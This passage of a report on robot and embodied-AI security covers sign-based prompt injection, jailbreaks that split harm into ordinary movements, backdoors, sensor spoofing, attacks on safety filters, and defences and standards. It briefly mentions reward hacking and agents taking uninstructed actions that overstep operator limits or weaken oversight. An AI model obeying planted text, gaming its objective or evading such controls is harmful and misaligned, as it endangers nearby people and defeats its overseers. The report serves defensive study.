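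Attacks that imitate only part of a real signal are easier to detect. RISiren, a metasurface attack from 2024, reproduced the frequency shifts of a movement by switching the metasurface quickly between two settings. This could mislead a model that relied only on those shifts, but it left an unnatural, square pattern in the raw data. Kortz and colleagues also cite research in which attackers hid real objects from car radar or added false ones, using specially shaped reflectors or transmitting their own signals.

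### What a false reading could set off

None of these experiments connected the spoofed sensor to a working fall alarm or robot, so the consequences have to be inferred. The easiest to foresee are those of a falsely detected fall. The five activities in the 2026 tests didn't include falling, but RISiren had already simulated falls. If a household agent unlocks the front door for an ambulance crew when it detects a fall, a burglar could spoof a fall to get in. A care home that received false alarms night after night might switch the system off and then miss a real fall without any further attack.

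To hide a real fall, the board would have to cancel the reflections of a moving body as they arose, whereas Kortz and colleagues only added events to a still room. But a person who has collapsed and stopped breathing is also still, so an attacker could in principle add the signal of steady breathing. An agent that used breathing to decide whether to call for help might then wait. The attacker would first have to adapt the board's settings to the room with the person lying in it, which nobody has tried.

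A robot that detects an imaginary person in its path would probably stop unnecessarily. That is a nuisance in a warehouse, and worse if the robot is bringing someone medicine. Hiding a real person from the robot's sensors could cause a collision. The work on car radar gives some reason to take this risk seriously, though it involved different sensors and methods. Standards bodies are already studying radio sensing as a way for factory robots and drones to avoid collisions.

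Encrypting the reports that Wi-Fi devices exchange would prevent an eavesdropper from reading the information that the breathing attack relies on. Encryption would not help an agent recognise a false measurement, because the measurement comes from the genuine sensor and passes every check of its origin. A second kind of sensor, such as a pressure mat beside the bed, could contradict the false measurement unless the attacker had prepared for it too.

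## How large is the danger in practice?

A successful attack in a laboratory shows that the attack is possible. The danger also depends on how often people try it elsewhere, how often it works and how much harm it does. Researchers have little of that information about robots. They have counted disclosed flaws and published papers and graded robots' defences, but none of these directly measures danger.

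### A database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required physical access. The other 229 presumably required existing access to the machine, such as a user account.

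Only 255 records concern robots specifically, so the 79.1% mostly describes drones and AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing any action from a user. The group judged that 81 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis and that these are not proven attacks.

The worst flaws would be both safety-related and open to any stranger on the network, but we can't tell from these totals how many are both. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 81, because 167 of the 255 flaws are open to strangers and 81 are safety-related.

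The group found confirmed fixes for 127 of the robot flaws (49.8%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. This is consistent with the slower pace of robot updates, but some flaws without a confirmed fix may have been fixed.

Even a severe flaw may be hard to exploit. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes one in Universal Robots' factory arms, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. If the owner has enabled a particular network service, anyone who can reach its port can run commands on the arm's controller without logging in. However, a company firewall would normally block outsiders from that port. When the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of attacks that used it.

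### Researchers find flaws where they look

*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) presents an earlier catalogue and defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that an attacker can use directly to gain access. A catalogue can include only the mistakes that someone has looked for, found and published. Unitree's list of flaws is long partly because its robots are affordable, so more people can examine them.

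Some of the companies that catalogue robot flaws know the field well but also sell protection against those flaws, so a single company's interests can shape the record too. In the CVE Program's *Our CVE Story From Robot Security Research to Managing Robot Vulnerabilities* (2021), Alias Robotics reports that it had issued more than 30 CVE numbers for flaws in robots or their parts since February 2020, most of them for flaws found through its own research. VicOne, the security company that helped build the new database, also assigns CVE numbers, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

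AI is making security flaws much easier to find. Fortune (2026) reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. IOActive (2026), a security firm, argues that attacking robots no longer requires the specialised knowledge it once did. The number of known flaws could therefore rise steeply even if robots became no less secure.

*Found, but not fixed* (invidis, 2026) reports that the German router maker Fritz! ran AI models over its own operating system and got about 5,000 findings, a number that mainly reflects how intensively it searched. The article also cites a comparison in which three AI models agreed on only one of 121 findings. Human review cut the share rated high or critical from 45% to 26%. The low agreement between models suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered, that many findings are false alarms, or both.

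Lists of incidents can include flaws that attackers may never have exploited. VicOne's count of more than 20 public "security incidents and vulnerability disclosures" involving physical AI in 18 months combines attacks with such flaws. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026), an entry about the harm that a flaw in robot software could cause.

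Decoy systems, which record attempts to break in, give better evidence of what attackers do. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs such decoys. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. These were attempts on decoys, not successful attacks on robots, but decoy robots could provide the same kind of data.

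### Scoring a humanoid

In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) of Ben-Gurion University tried to measure how well a humanoid is protected. They selected 89 of 530 papers and extracted 39 attacks and 35 defences, which they sorted into seven layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Attacks | Defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Hardware, motors and power | 5 | 5 |
| Sensing and perception | Cameras, laser scanners and other sensors | 5 | 5 |
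| Data processing | Fast calculations, such as those for balance | 4 | 4 |
| Middleware | Messages between programs | 4 | 4 |
| Decision-making | Planning and learned behaviour | 11 | 7 |
| Application | Task scripts and programming interfaces | 5 | 5 |
| Social interface | Speech, gestures and people's trust | 5 | 5 |

Much of the evidence comes from other machines. For sabotaged parts, for example, the study cites a weakened drone propeller. One of the 39 attacks, reward hacking, needs no attacker. It occurs when an AI system finds a way to earn a high score without doing its task.

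The team's method, RISK-MAP, gives each attack i a severity ωᵢ = λᵢ × ιᵢ, where λᵢ is its likelihood and ιᵢ its impact, both between 0 and 1. Attacks that don't apply to a particular robot drop out. The assessors then grade how well each defence j could stop attack i (γᵢⱼ) and how fully the robot implements that defence (μⱼ), in steps of 0.25. The defences' combined coverage of the attack is

κᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − γᵢⱼ μⱼ),

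and the robot's score is its average coverage, weighted by severity:

score = 100 × Σᵢ ωᵢκᵢ / Σᵢ ωᵢ.

Here is one row of the matrix with invented grades. The attack is topic spoofing, in which someone publishes forged messages on the robot's internal network. A likelihood of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8 give a severity of 0.4. Authenticated messaging would stop the attack under most conditions (0.75), but the robot only partly implements it (0.5), so it counts for 0.375. Intrusion detection gets 0.5 and 0.25, so it counts for 0.125. If no other defence helps, the coverage is

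1 − (0.625 × 0.875) ≈ 0.45.

If only one other attack applies to this robot, with a severity of 0.2 and a coverage of 0.9, the robot scores (0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.9) / 0.6, or 60%.

If an assessor rated the authenticated messaging as nearly complete (0.75) instead of partial, coverage of the spoofing attack would rise from 45% to 62%. If the assessor decided that spoofing didn't apply to this robot, the overall score would rise from 60% to 90% without any new defence.

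The grades also depend heavily on judgement. Surve and colleagues assessed the robots from public datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, without testing them. They estimated likelihoods from known flaws, threat reports and expert opinion. Relying on known flaws introduces the same bias as the databases do, and the team knew of no major public attack on a humanoid that could have improved the estimates.

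The formula can also make weak protection look strong, because it assumes that defences work independently. One defence with the lowest non-zero grade on both scales counts as 6.25% coverage, and ten of them count as 48%. But an attacker with root access might switch off several at once.

SoftBank's social robot Pepper scored 39.9%, the G1 EDU 48.9% and Digit, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, 79.5%. To test these scores, the team recalculated them 1,000 times, randomly varying the inputs by up to 25%, and reported margins of 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

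This simulation shows that small random errors largely cancel out. It can't detect errors that all point the same way, as they would if datasheets made every defence sound better than it is. It also doesn't cover ordinary disagreements between assessors, which can be larger than the small errors it simulates. Moving a grade from 0.50 to 0.75, for example, changes it by 50%.

Surve and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank very different robots, because a less capable robot may score well only because it lacks vulnerable parts. They also calculated the risk of an attack spreading through three layers in turn. The worst path for Digit had a risk of 0.113, higher than the 0.078 they highlight for Pepper, even though Digit's overall score was twice Pepper's.

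RISK-MAP is more useful as a checklist for finding neglected defences in one robot than as an estimate of how likely that robot is to hurt someone. The G1 EDU's score of 48.9% doesn't mean that it would stop half of all attacks, and an attacker needs only one attack that works, such as Laflamme's Bluetooth attack.

### Counting papers

The Wuhan survey by Liu and colleagues covers 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026. Most of the attack research concerns perception and the interfaces through which a model issues actions, while defence research concentrates on checking and correcting actions as the robot runs. Liu and colleagues found little work on context and memory, middleware and networks, or communication between robots. They found more defences for the robot's estimate of the world than direct attacks on it.

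Only six of the survey's 58 attacks involve middleware, networks or external services, whereas an outsider could exploit nearly two-thirds of the robot flaws in the flaw database over a network. Much of this difference comes from what each project set out to collect. Fifty of the survey's attack records directly concern AI models in a robot's control loop, and only five come from its category for supporting infrastructure. The database collects disclosed flaws in products and software, which seldom include adversarial patches (visual patterns that fool a model).

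Only 36 of the survey's 61 defence records directly concern AI models in a robot's control loop, while 22 come from related work, such as autonomous driving. The survey therefore contains fewer defences designed for these robots than attacks on them, although its totals for attacks and defences are roughly equal.

As Liu and colleagues warn, a heavily studied attack surface isn't necessarily more dangerous in use. It may just be easier to study. A student can test a patch on an open model in simulation, but would need access to a whole fleet to test how a forged message spreads through one.

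The survey also records whether each attack was tested physically or in the real world, which is a better guide to danger than the number of papers. Among the attacks on robot models discussed earlier, TRAP, Tex3D, State Backdoor and MuTRAP were all tested on physical robots, while FreezeVLA and SilentDrift were tested only in simulation. But a physical test can mean hundreds of trials, as with State Backdoor, or one demonstration without a success rate, as with MuTRAP.

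### What attackers have done so far

As far as the public record shows, real adversaries have attacked cameras far more often than robots, but at least one case involved household robots. Australia's ABC reported that strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities in May 2024 and shouted racist abuse through their loudspeakers.

| Target or method | Strongest evidence | What the evidence lacks |
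| --- | --- | --- |
| Street and building cameras | Attacks by real adversaries | A reliable count of successful break-ins |
| Robot vacuums | Attacks by real adversaries | Evidence that criminals used the much larger DJI and Shark flaws |
| Humanoids and robot dogs, through radios and networks | Tests on real robots | A major public attack by an adversary |
| Speech and signs aimed at robots | Tests on real robots | Success rates for current models in everyday use |
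| Signs aimed at camera glasses | Tests on real glasses | Success rates for the glasses' own assistant |
| Calendar invitations and notifications | Tests on a live household assistant | Known victims |
| Printed patches and textures | Tests on real robot arms | Reliable control without access to a model's weights |
| Backdoors in robot models | Tests on a real robot arm | A poisoned model discovered in a commercial robot |
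| False Wi-Fi reflections | Tests with real radio equipment | A working alarm or robot that acts on the false reading |
| Freezing images and slowly growing errors | Simulation | A physical test |

Even a test on a real robot may be weak evidence. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, VicOne's researchers showed a robot dog a picture of a smiling woman, which it had learned to answer with a heart gesture. When they put a flyer with bold text about combat in front of the picture, the dog threw a punch instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The demonstration shows that a flyer can change what a physical robot does, but the researchers had trained the dog to make the attacking gesture, and the article doesn't give the number of trials.

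None of these databases, surveys or tests documents a malicious attack on an AI-driven robot that injured someone. The most serious reported consequences involve hacked cameras, which states have allegedly used to prepare or assess military strikes.

The lack of documented injuries is only modest reassurance, because few humanoids have been in use for long. If they had worked a total of 20,000 robot-years without one such injury, the true rate could still be three per 20,000 robot-years, since there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none at that rate (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A million robots would then cause about 150 injuries a year. This assumes a constant rate, but the rate could rise as more robots work in public places.

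It also assumes that someone would recognise the attack. If a robot hurt a person after obeying a planted sign, its logs would contain no evidence of a break-in, and the attacker could remove the sign before investigators arrived. They might then record the injury as an accident.

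## Which defences work, and where do they fail?

A planted sign may leave no trace for investigators, so a robot's owner needs defences that act before the robot moves. Researchers have tested defences at almost every stage of the control loop, from the keys that protect an update to the signal that halts the legs. Some stop nearly every attack they target, but each misses attacks that another defence has to catch. Even safety filters, which have a mathematical guarantee, can fail when a robot receives ordinary requests in an unlucky order.

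### Signatures, keys and isolated networks

A maker signs an update with a secret key. Each robot holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so the robot can reject a file that someone has altered. Secure boot, one of the hardware defences in the survey by Surve and colleagues, runs a similar check each time the robot starts. These checks take almost no time, but they fail if the secret key leaks, and they can't catch a bad update that the maker itself signed. Unitree's updates had a related weakness in early 2026, because outsiders could obtain the key material that protected them.

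Giving each robot its own key can stop a thief who extracts one key from controlling other robots, but only if the server also limits what each key can do. The Shark vacuums had separate certificates but were still exposed because the cloud let one vacuum command others.

Network isolation puts the robot on a part of the network that other devices can't reach. It would have kept most outsiders away from the file-upload flaw in the G1 EDU, though not from the Bluetooth flaw. The owner may also lose remote control, cloud AI and automatic updates. Messages inside the robot need protection too. ROS 2 can encrypt them and check who sent them, but Liu and colleagues cite research showing that badly stored keys and configuration mistakes can leave openings even with these features switched on. Of 61 defence records, they found only two that cover middleware and networks, so few measurements are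 available.

Isolation can also apply to the language models in a team of robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a defence that uses separate model calls, so that text planted for one robot doesn't automatically reach the others. One strengthened injection still succeeded in 10% of trials.

### Text that a robot may read but not obey

In Samarakoon and Muthugala's sorting task, a model hijacked by a note had nearly always read the note and prioritised it over the user. The model's written reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. The researchers tested three simple defences: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, asking the same model in a fresh call whether the plan matched the command, and covering all text in the picture before the model received it. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

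| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction was the least reliable defence. Under one phrasing of the user's command, GPT-4o still followed two of the 20 notes every time. The second check requires another model call, and the checking model receives the same note. Covering the text stopped every attack, but it also prevents a robot from identifying a medicine by its label. The filter that Li and colleagues tested on photographs from glasses is designed to avoid this by blurring only suspicious text.

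Another approach lets the model read everything but does not let it change the task. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) turns the user's request into a structured mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, and an expiry time. The user reviews the mission and signs it digitally. Software outside the model then labels each piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the robot's memory. Each field of the mission accepts updates only from certain sources. For example, a trusted sensor can update the robot's position, but only an operator or supervisor can change its destination.

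The robot carries out action a in state s at time t only if

G_A(s, a, t) = 1 and G_S(s, a) = 1,

where G_A checks the action against the signed mission and G_S checks whether it is physically safe. The parcel robot could still read the false notice in the corridor, and its model might even plan a trip to the side exit, but the mission check would reject the new destination.

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 actions that were physically harmless but unauthorised, such as reusing an old mission or giving one robot a mission signed for another. A safety check alone allowed all 11. The two checks together blocked all 11 and allowed seven legitimate actions.

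The researchers then ran 240 attacks on two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 18% to 20% of trials, depending on the method, and Qwen2.5 7B in 60% to 83%. Together the models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the mission check rejected every one.

That perfect score is more like a passed software test than a measured success rate, because the check compares fields by fixed rules and the attacks changed fields that the rules covered. In an early run, the mission left out the condition that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low, so the check approved an unauthorised return. All of these tests used symbolic actions, without a robot or a full simulator.

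The check should be quick, since the software can verify the signature once and then mostly look up permitted values. The bigger drawback is lost flexibility, because a robot whose destination really has closed must wait for someone to sign a new mission. The system also can't correct a mission that the user wrote wrongly, and false location data could make it approve the right action in the wrong room. It may not protect against signs that misdescribe the surroundings, like the one that misled the drone about the roof.

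### Comparing one sensor with another

Source labels don't help against a beam of light shone into the camera. The robot can instead compare the camera's readings with a laser scanner's, or each new reading with the previous one.

Suppose a robot has two distance sensors with independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 cm. If the robot compares the readings ten times a second and stops whenever they differ by more than three standard deviations, or 12.7 cm, random error alone will stop it about every 37 seconds. Raising the limit to five standard deviations, or about 21 cm, reduces false stops to about one every two days. But an attacker who shifts one sensor's readings by 8 cm would then go unnoticed for almost two minutes on average.

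Comparing two sensors' readings fails to expose an attacker who deceives both consistently. Surve and colleagues found that researchers typically test sensor defences against one type of attack at a time, so there is little evidence of how well they work against coordinated attacks. In their survey of more than 500 papers, Li and colleagues at Fudan list fragile sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

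Giving a safety check more information can weaken it. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the robot's camera picture to the input of two programs that screen requests for danger. The share of attacks that got past rose from 40.0% to 54.5% for Llama Guard 3 Vision and from 33.1% to 64.1% for EMBGuard. The researchers suggest that pictures full of harmless household objects diluted the warning signs in the text. They recommend cross-checking the text and picture instead of feeding both to one model.

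*ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Wi-Fi sensing system that takes no action when its confidence is low and attaches a cryptographic proof of which model produced each action. The proof would not reveal that a metasurface had falsified the radio measurement before the model received it.

### Checking requests, plans and actions

A guardrail is a separate program that inspects the inputs or outputs of a robot's model and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails in a simulated household where GPT-4o planned the robot's actions, using 300 harmful instructions, 300 safe ones and five jailbreak methods. The table shows the share of attacks that caused the intended harm and the guardrails' adverse effects on safe tasks.

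| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks ending in harm | Safe tasks interrupted | Time, compared with no guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | 0% | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The request | 20.1% | 2.7% | About 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard, text only | The plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | About 1 |
| AgentSpec | Each action, using fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.03 |
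| RoboSafe | Each action, with a language model's help | 5.8% | 91.0% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe's low harm rate is misleading. It intervened in 92.8% of attacks but also in 91.0% of safe tasks, so it barely distinguished between them. A program that blocked 91% of everything at random would have cut the harm rate to about 4.3%, which is lower than RoboSafe's rate. Llama Guard distinguished attacks from safe tasks much better when it checked requests, although one attack in five still ended in harm.

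A guardrail that checks later has more information, but the robot may have started acting by then. When a program checks actions individually, the robot may have carried out the first few before the program reaches a forbidden one. If the robot has already switched on a stove, stopping it at that point leaves the stove on.

RoboGuard, another of the six, translates general safety rules into formal logic that fits the current scene. One such rule might be that the microwave must never run with metal inside. It then checks the robot's plan against these rules and requests a new plan if it finds a violation. In the simulated household, RoboGuard reduced harm to 23.9%, but tasks took 2.8 times as long. The check alone took 7.6 seconds per task, which is tolerable before a robot sets off but far too slow to check each movement.

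In tests on Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, RoboGuard blocked many automated jailbreaks but few attacks that described the harmful act as a series of ordinary movements. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that RoboGuard cut the success rate of the automated jailbreak RoboPAIR from 81.1% to 31.1%, but the attacks disguised as ordinary movements still succeeded 94.4% of the time. *RoboJailBench* (2026), the source of this test, shows the same pattern for a smaller group of requests that involved acting without permission. RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 90% to 35% and allowed all the legitimate tasks, but the disguised requests succeeded 95% of the time with or without it.

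A rule can't forbid every movement that might be harmful in some context. Liu and colleagues add that a checker may share the planner's weaknesses if both use the same model, and that even a flawless checker will approve a dangerous plan if it receives a false description of the room. A vision-language-action (VLA) model may not produce a written plan to check.

Builders can also limit a robot's actions with checks that run outside the model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ROSClaw, which checks each proposed action against limits the operator can configure. Some language models proposed forbidden actions up to 4.8 times as often as others, so an owner who switches models would be unwise to rely on the new one to respect the limits. The checks still allow any harmful action that stays within the limits.

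### How a safety filter works

A safety filter changes the controller's commands only as much as needed to prevent a collision. It calculates the change at each control step, without using a language model to interpret the movement.

The filter measures danger with a *safety index*, φ(x), where x is the robot's state. If the robot must stay at least d_min from an obstacle and its actual distance is d(x), the simplest index is

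φ(x) = d_min − d(x).

The index is negative when the robot has room to spare, zero at the minimum distance and positive when the robot is too close. A *control barrier function* (CBF) filter accepts a command u only if

φ̇(x, u) ≤ −λφ(x),

where φ̇ is the rate at which the index changes and λ is a positive setting called the gain. Far from an obstacle, φ is well below zero, so the right-hand side is large and the robot may approach quickly. The permitted speed then shrinks to zero as the robot nears the minimum distance. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to u_ref, the command the controller wanted, by minimising ‖u − u_ref‖².

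If the robot starts at a safe distance, the index is guaranteed never to rise above zero, but only if the filter can satisfy the condition at every moment.

Suppose a robot is 1.0 m from a wall, must keep 0.5 m clear and can brake at 1 m/s². Its index is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. When it heads straight for the wall at speed v, the index rises at the same rate, so the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.5λ.

A robot moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where a is its braking rate. With a gain of 1 per second, the filter allows 0.5 m/s, so the robot needs 0.125 m and can stop well before the wall. With a gain of 5, the filter allows 2.5 m/s. The robot then needs 3.1 m and hits the wall at about 2.1 m/s, even if it brakes as hard as it can from the start.

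The command satisfied the formula when the filter approved it, but to keep satisfying the formula, the robot would immediately have to brake at λv = 12.5 m/s², more than twelve times what it can manage. With a gain of 1, it would need to brake at only 0.5 m/s². The lower gain is safe here, but it makes the robot slow down early near every obstacle.

### Ordinary requests that defeat the filter

The right setting is much harder to find for a robot arm with many joints, because it depends on the arm's position, its speed and the obstacles around it. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Arizona State University and Carnegie Mellon University, tested seven filters to see whether an attacker could exploit a poor setting just by giving the robot a normal task.

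| Filter | When it steps in | What it requires of the safety index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) | When the robot reaches the minimum distance or gets too close | Once the robot is too close, the index must fall at a fixed rate |
| Sublevel Safe Set (SSS) | As for SSA | The closer the robot gets, the faster the index must fall |
| Control barrier function (CBF) | At every step | The condition above |
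| Relaxed SSA, relaxed SSS and relaxed CBF | Similar to the original filters | The index may miss the required rate, at a penalty |
| Projected SSA | As for SSA | The index may miss the required rate by the smallest possible amount |

In one of the researchers' examples, a hospital robot is taking medicine to a patient when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The robot can do either job safely if it does only that one, but fetching the water may leave its body in a position from which the filter can't protect it during the delivery. The researchers counted an attack only if the original task worked by itself, the added task worked, and the original task then failed.

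The filter can fail because it demands too little or too much. When a robot's commands set acceleration, the index usually takes account of speed as well as distance, for example as

φ = d_min − d − kḋ,

where ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes and k is a positive constant. The index can then fall because an arm is slowing down, even though the arm is still getting closer to the obstacle. If the required rate of fall is too low, the arm may hit the obstacle while obeying the filter. If the rate is too high, the joints may be unable to produce any movement that satisfies it.

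Bao and colleagues saw both problems with SSA in a single scenario. Raising the required rate stopped the attack at first, but above a certain value the attack worked again. The part nearest the obstacle changed as the arm moved, at one point from the wrist to the elbow, and these parts differed in how quickly they could move away. The filters also check only the next step, so a command that is safe now can lead to a position with no safe way out.

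In simulations with one obstacle, the researchers found a successful attack on every filter. They then reproduced one randomly chosen scenario per filter on a real Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a fixed obstacle, and saw the same kind of failure each time. In their most detailed example, the arm completed its original movement without touching anything, but hit the obstacle when the added task came first. They report no success rate over repeated physical trials.

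The team also built a program that searches for such tasks in simulation. The results table covers 40 vulnerable scenarios, although the text gives the number as 35. With 125 trials per scenario, the program found 3,277 successful attacks, 1.86 times as many as the 1,760 found by random guessing. Random guessing still found at least one successful attack in every scenario. The researchers selected scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable, so they can't estimate how often a robot in a real hospital would be in one.

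The attacker also needs to know the filter's settings, where the obstacles are and the robot's original task. Someone could learn the settings by studying an identical robot, but predicting the task would be harder in a busy building. The study shows that a filter's guarantee for one task can't be assumed to hold for another without checking the filter's settings. It doesn't show that a G1 as sold has this flaw, because these filters came from a research testbed and makers don't yet include them in humanoids' default software.

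Refusing to insert new tasks into an existing schedule would block this attack on scheduled tasks, but it would make the robot less useful. Filters that look further ahead could address the cause, but Bao and colleagues consider building one with a full guarantee of this kind an open research problem. Even an ideal filter would only prevent collisions with obstacles at known positions. It wouldn't stop a robot from spying on someone, and an attacker who falsified the distance d(x) could make it allow a collision.

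### Stopping a robot that falls without power

A factory machine's emergency stop usually cuts the power, and the machine comes to rest. A walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut, so it needs power and working balance software to stop safely.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tested an alternative at Siemens. They put a Unitree G1 EDU in a 3 by 1.5 metre work area with an emergency button and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it). Either one signals a safety controller, which sends a stop message by radio. A program on the robot then tells the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot also halts if the messages stop arriving, so cutting the connection doesn't disable the stop.

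The researchers broke the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. They put the worst-case response to a stop signal at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1.0 second for the robot to halt, assuming a radio delay of 39 milliseconds. If the message took the full 192 milliseconds allowed before the system treats the connection as lost, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

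Engineers who position light curtains assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. At that speed, a person covers almost 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is more than the width of the test area, and the robot may be walking towards them. This kind of stop therefore requires extra floor space. It may also take longer if the signal arrives while the robot has one foot in the air, because the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still. Stopping too abruptly could make it fall.

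Twelve successes in 12 trials are encouraging but statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. By comparison, the power switches in a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines have an estimated 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 79,000 years of operation. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the G1's balance software. Ding and colleagues have not yet published how reliably the robot stops when someone presses the button or crosses the light curtain during a task.

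The stop bypasses the model that plans the robot's actions, so a jailbreak or a misleading sign can't override it. But the program that receives the stop message runs on the G1's ordinary onboard computer, where an attacker with root access could probably disable it. An attacker could also halt the robot at any time by jamming the radio. Ding and colleagues plan to move the receiving program to a computer built for safety functions, which would make it harder to tamper with, but the robot would still need its balance software to stay upright.

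## What do security and safety standards say about these machines?

Long-established standards cover emergency stops on factory machines, but ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has not yet published a safety standard for industrial robots that must balance. Ding and colleagues therefore had less guidance at Siemens. Other standards cover parts of the problem, such as the AI model, the network connection and the robot's arms. These standards are voluntary, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade group A3, points out in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that companies have to follow a standard once customers or regulators demand certification.

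### Security standards for AI

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted a security standard for AI systems of all kinds on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), covers a system from design to disposal. European countries had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

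EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and AI failures. It defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model err or do something unintended by giving it specially crafted input, a definition that covers a misleading sign.

Developers must also manage the risks of functions that a product doesn't need. The standard's example is a model that can handle several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. This doesn't quite fit a robot, which needs its camera, but a robot that only has to avoid obstacles doesn't need to read text. Its maker could reasonably apply the clause by masking all text in the camera images before they reach the model.

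The ETSI standard contains nothing specific to sensors or motors. It requires a security assessment before release but doesn't list the attacks to try, so a developer could test a robot's model with hostile typed requests but not with hostile instructions on a sign in view of its camera. A companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess compliance.

Another clause, which may have a more immediate effect, says that developers must tell the operator about any threat they can't remove, and the operator must tell the users. Nobody has a complete remedy for planted text, so anyone who buys a robot that can read should receive a warning about it.

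The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on similar guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI, and it recommends securing AI systems against adversarial inputs. The draft leaves "AI" undefined so that the guidance applies as widely as possible, which would include robots. It covers only cybersecurity, so it could help a company protect a robot's model but isn't meant to determine which movements are safe.

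The profile is still unfinished. Collins (2025) reported in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* that NIST planned the next draft for 2026. NIST held working sessions on it in April and May and was still reviewing comments in mid-November, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. The new name follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

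Security teams also use catalogues of attacks. NIST's AI 100-2, updated in March 2025, gives standard names to attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, collects attackers' techniques, including tampering with the physical surroundings a model gets its data from. OWASP, a software security non-profit, put the hijacking of an agent's goal first in its 2025 list of ten risks for agentic applications.

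An assessor could describe a sign attack using any of these catalogues, but none of them defines what a system must do to pass. EN 304 223 refers readers to ATLAS, an earlier edition of AI 100-2 and another OWASP resource, but only as useful reading, so a developer can ignore them and still comply.

### An incident definition that leaves out attacks

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that overstep their limits. They include giving each agent as little access as possible, keeping it away from the logs of its behaviour, and verifying that containment works before restarting the agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies' examples of an incident include an agent's unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, the parts that produce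 movement.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially before release, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies that deploy such agents may also use the practices.

The central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the agencies exclude actions caused by a prompt injection or a backdoor.

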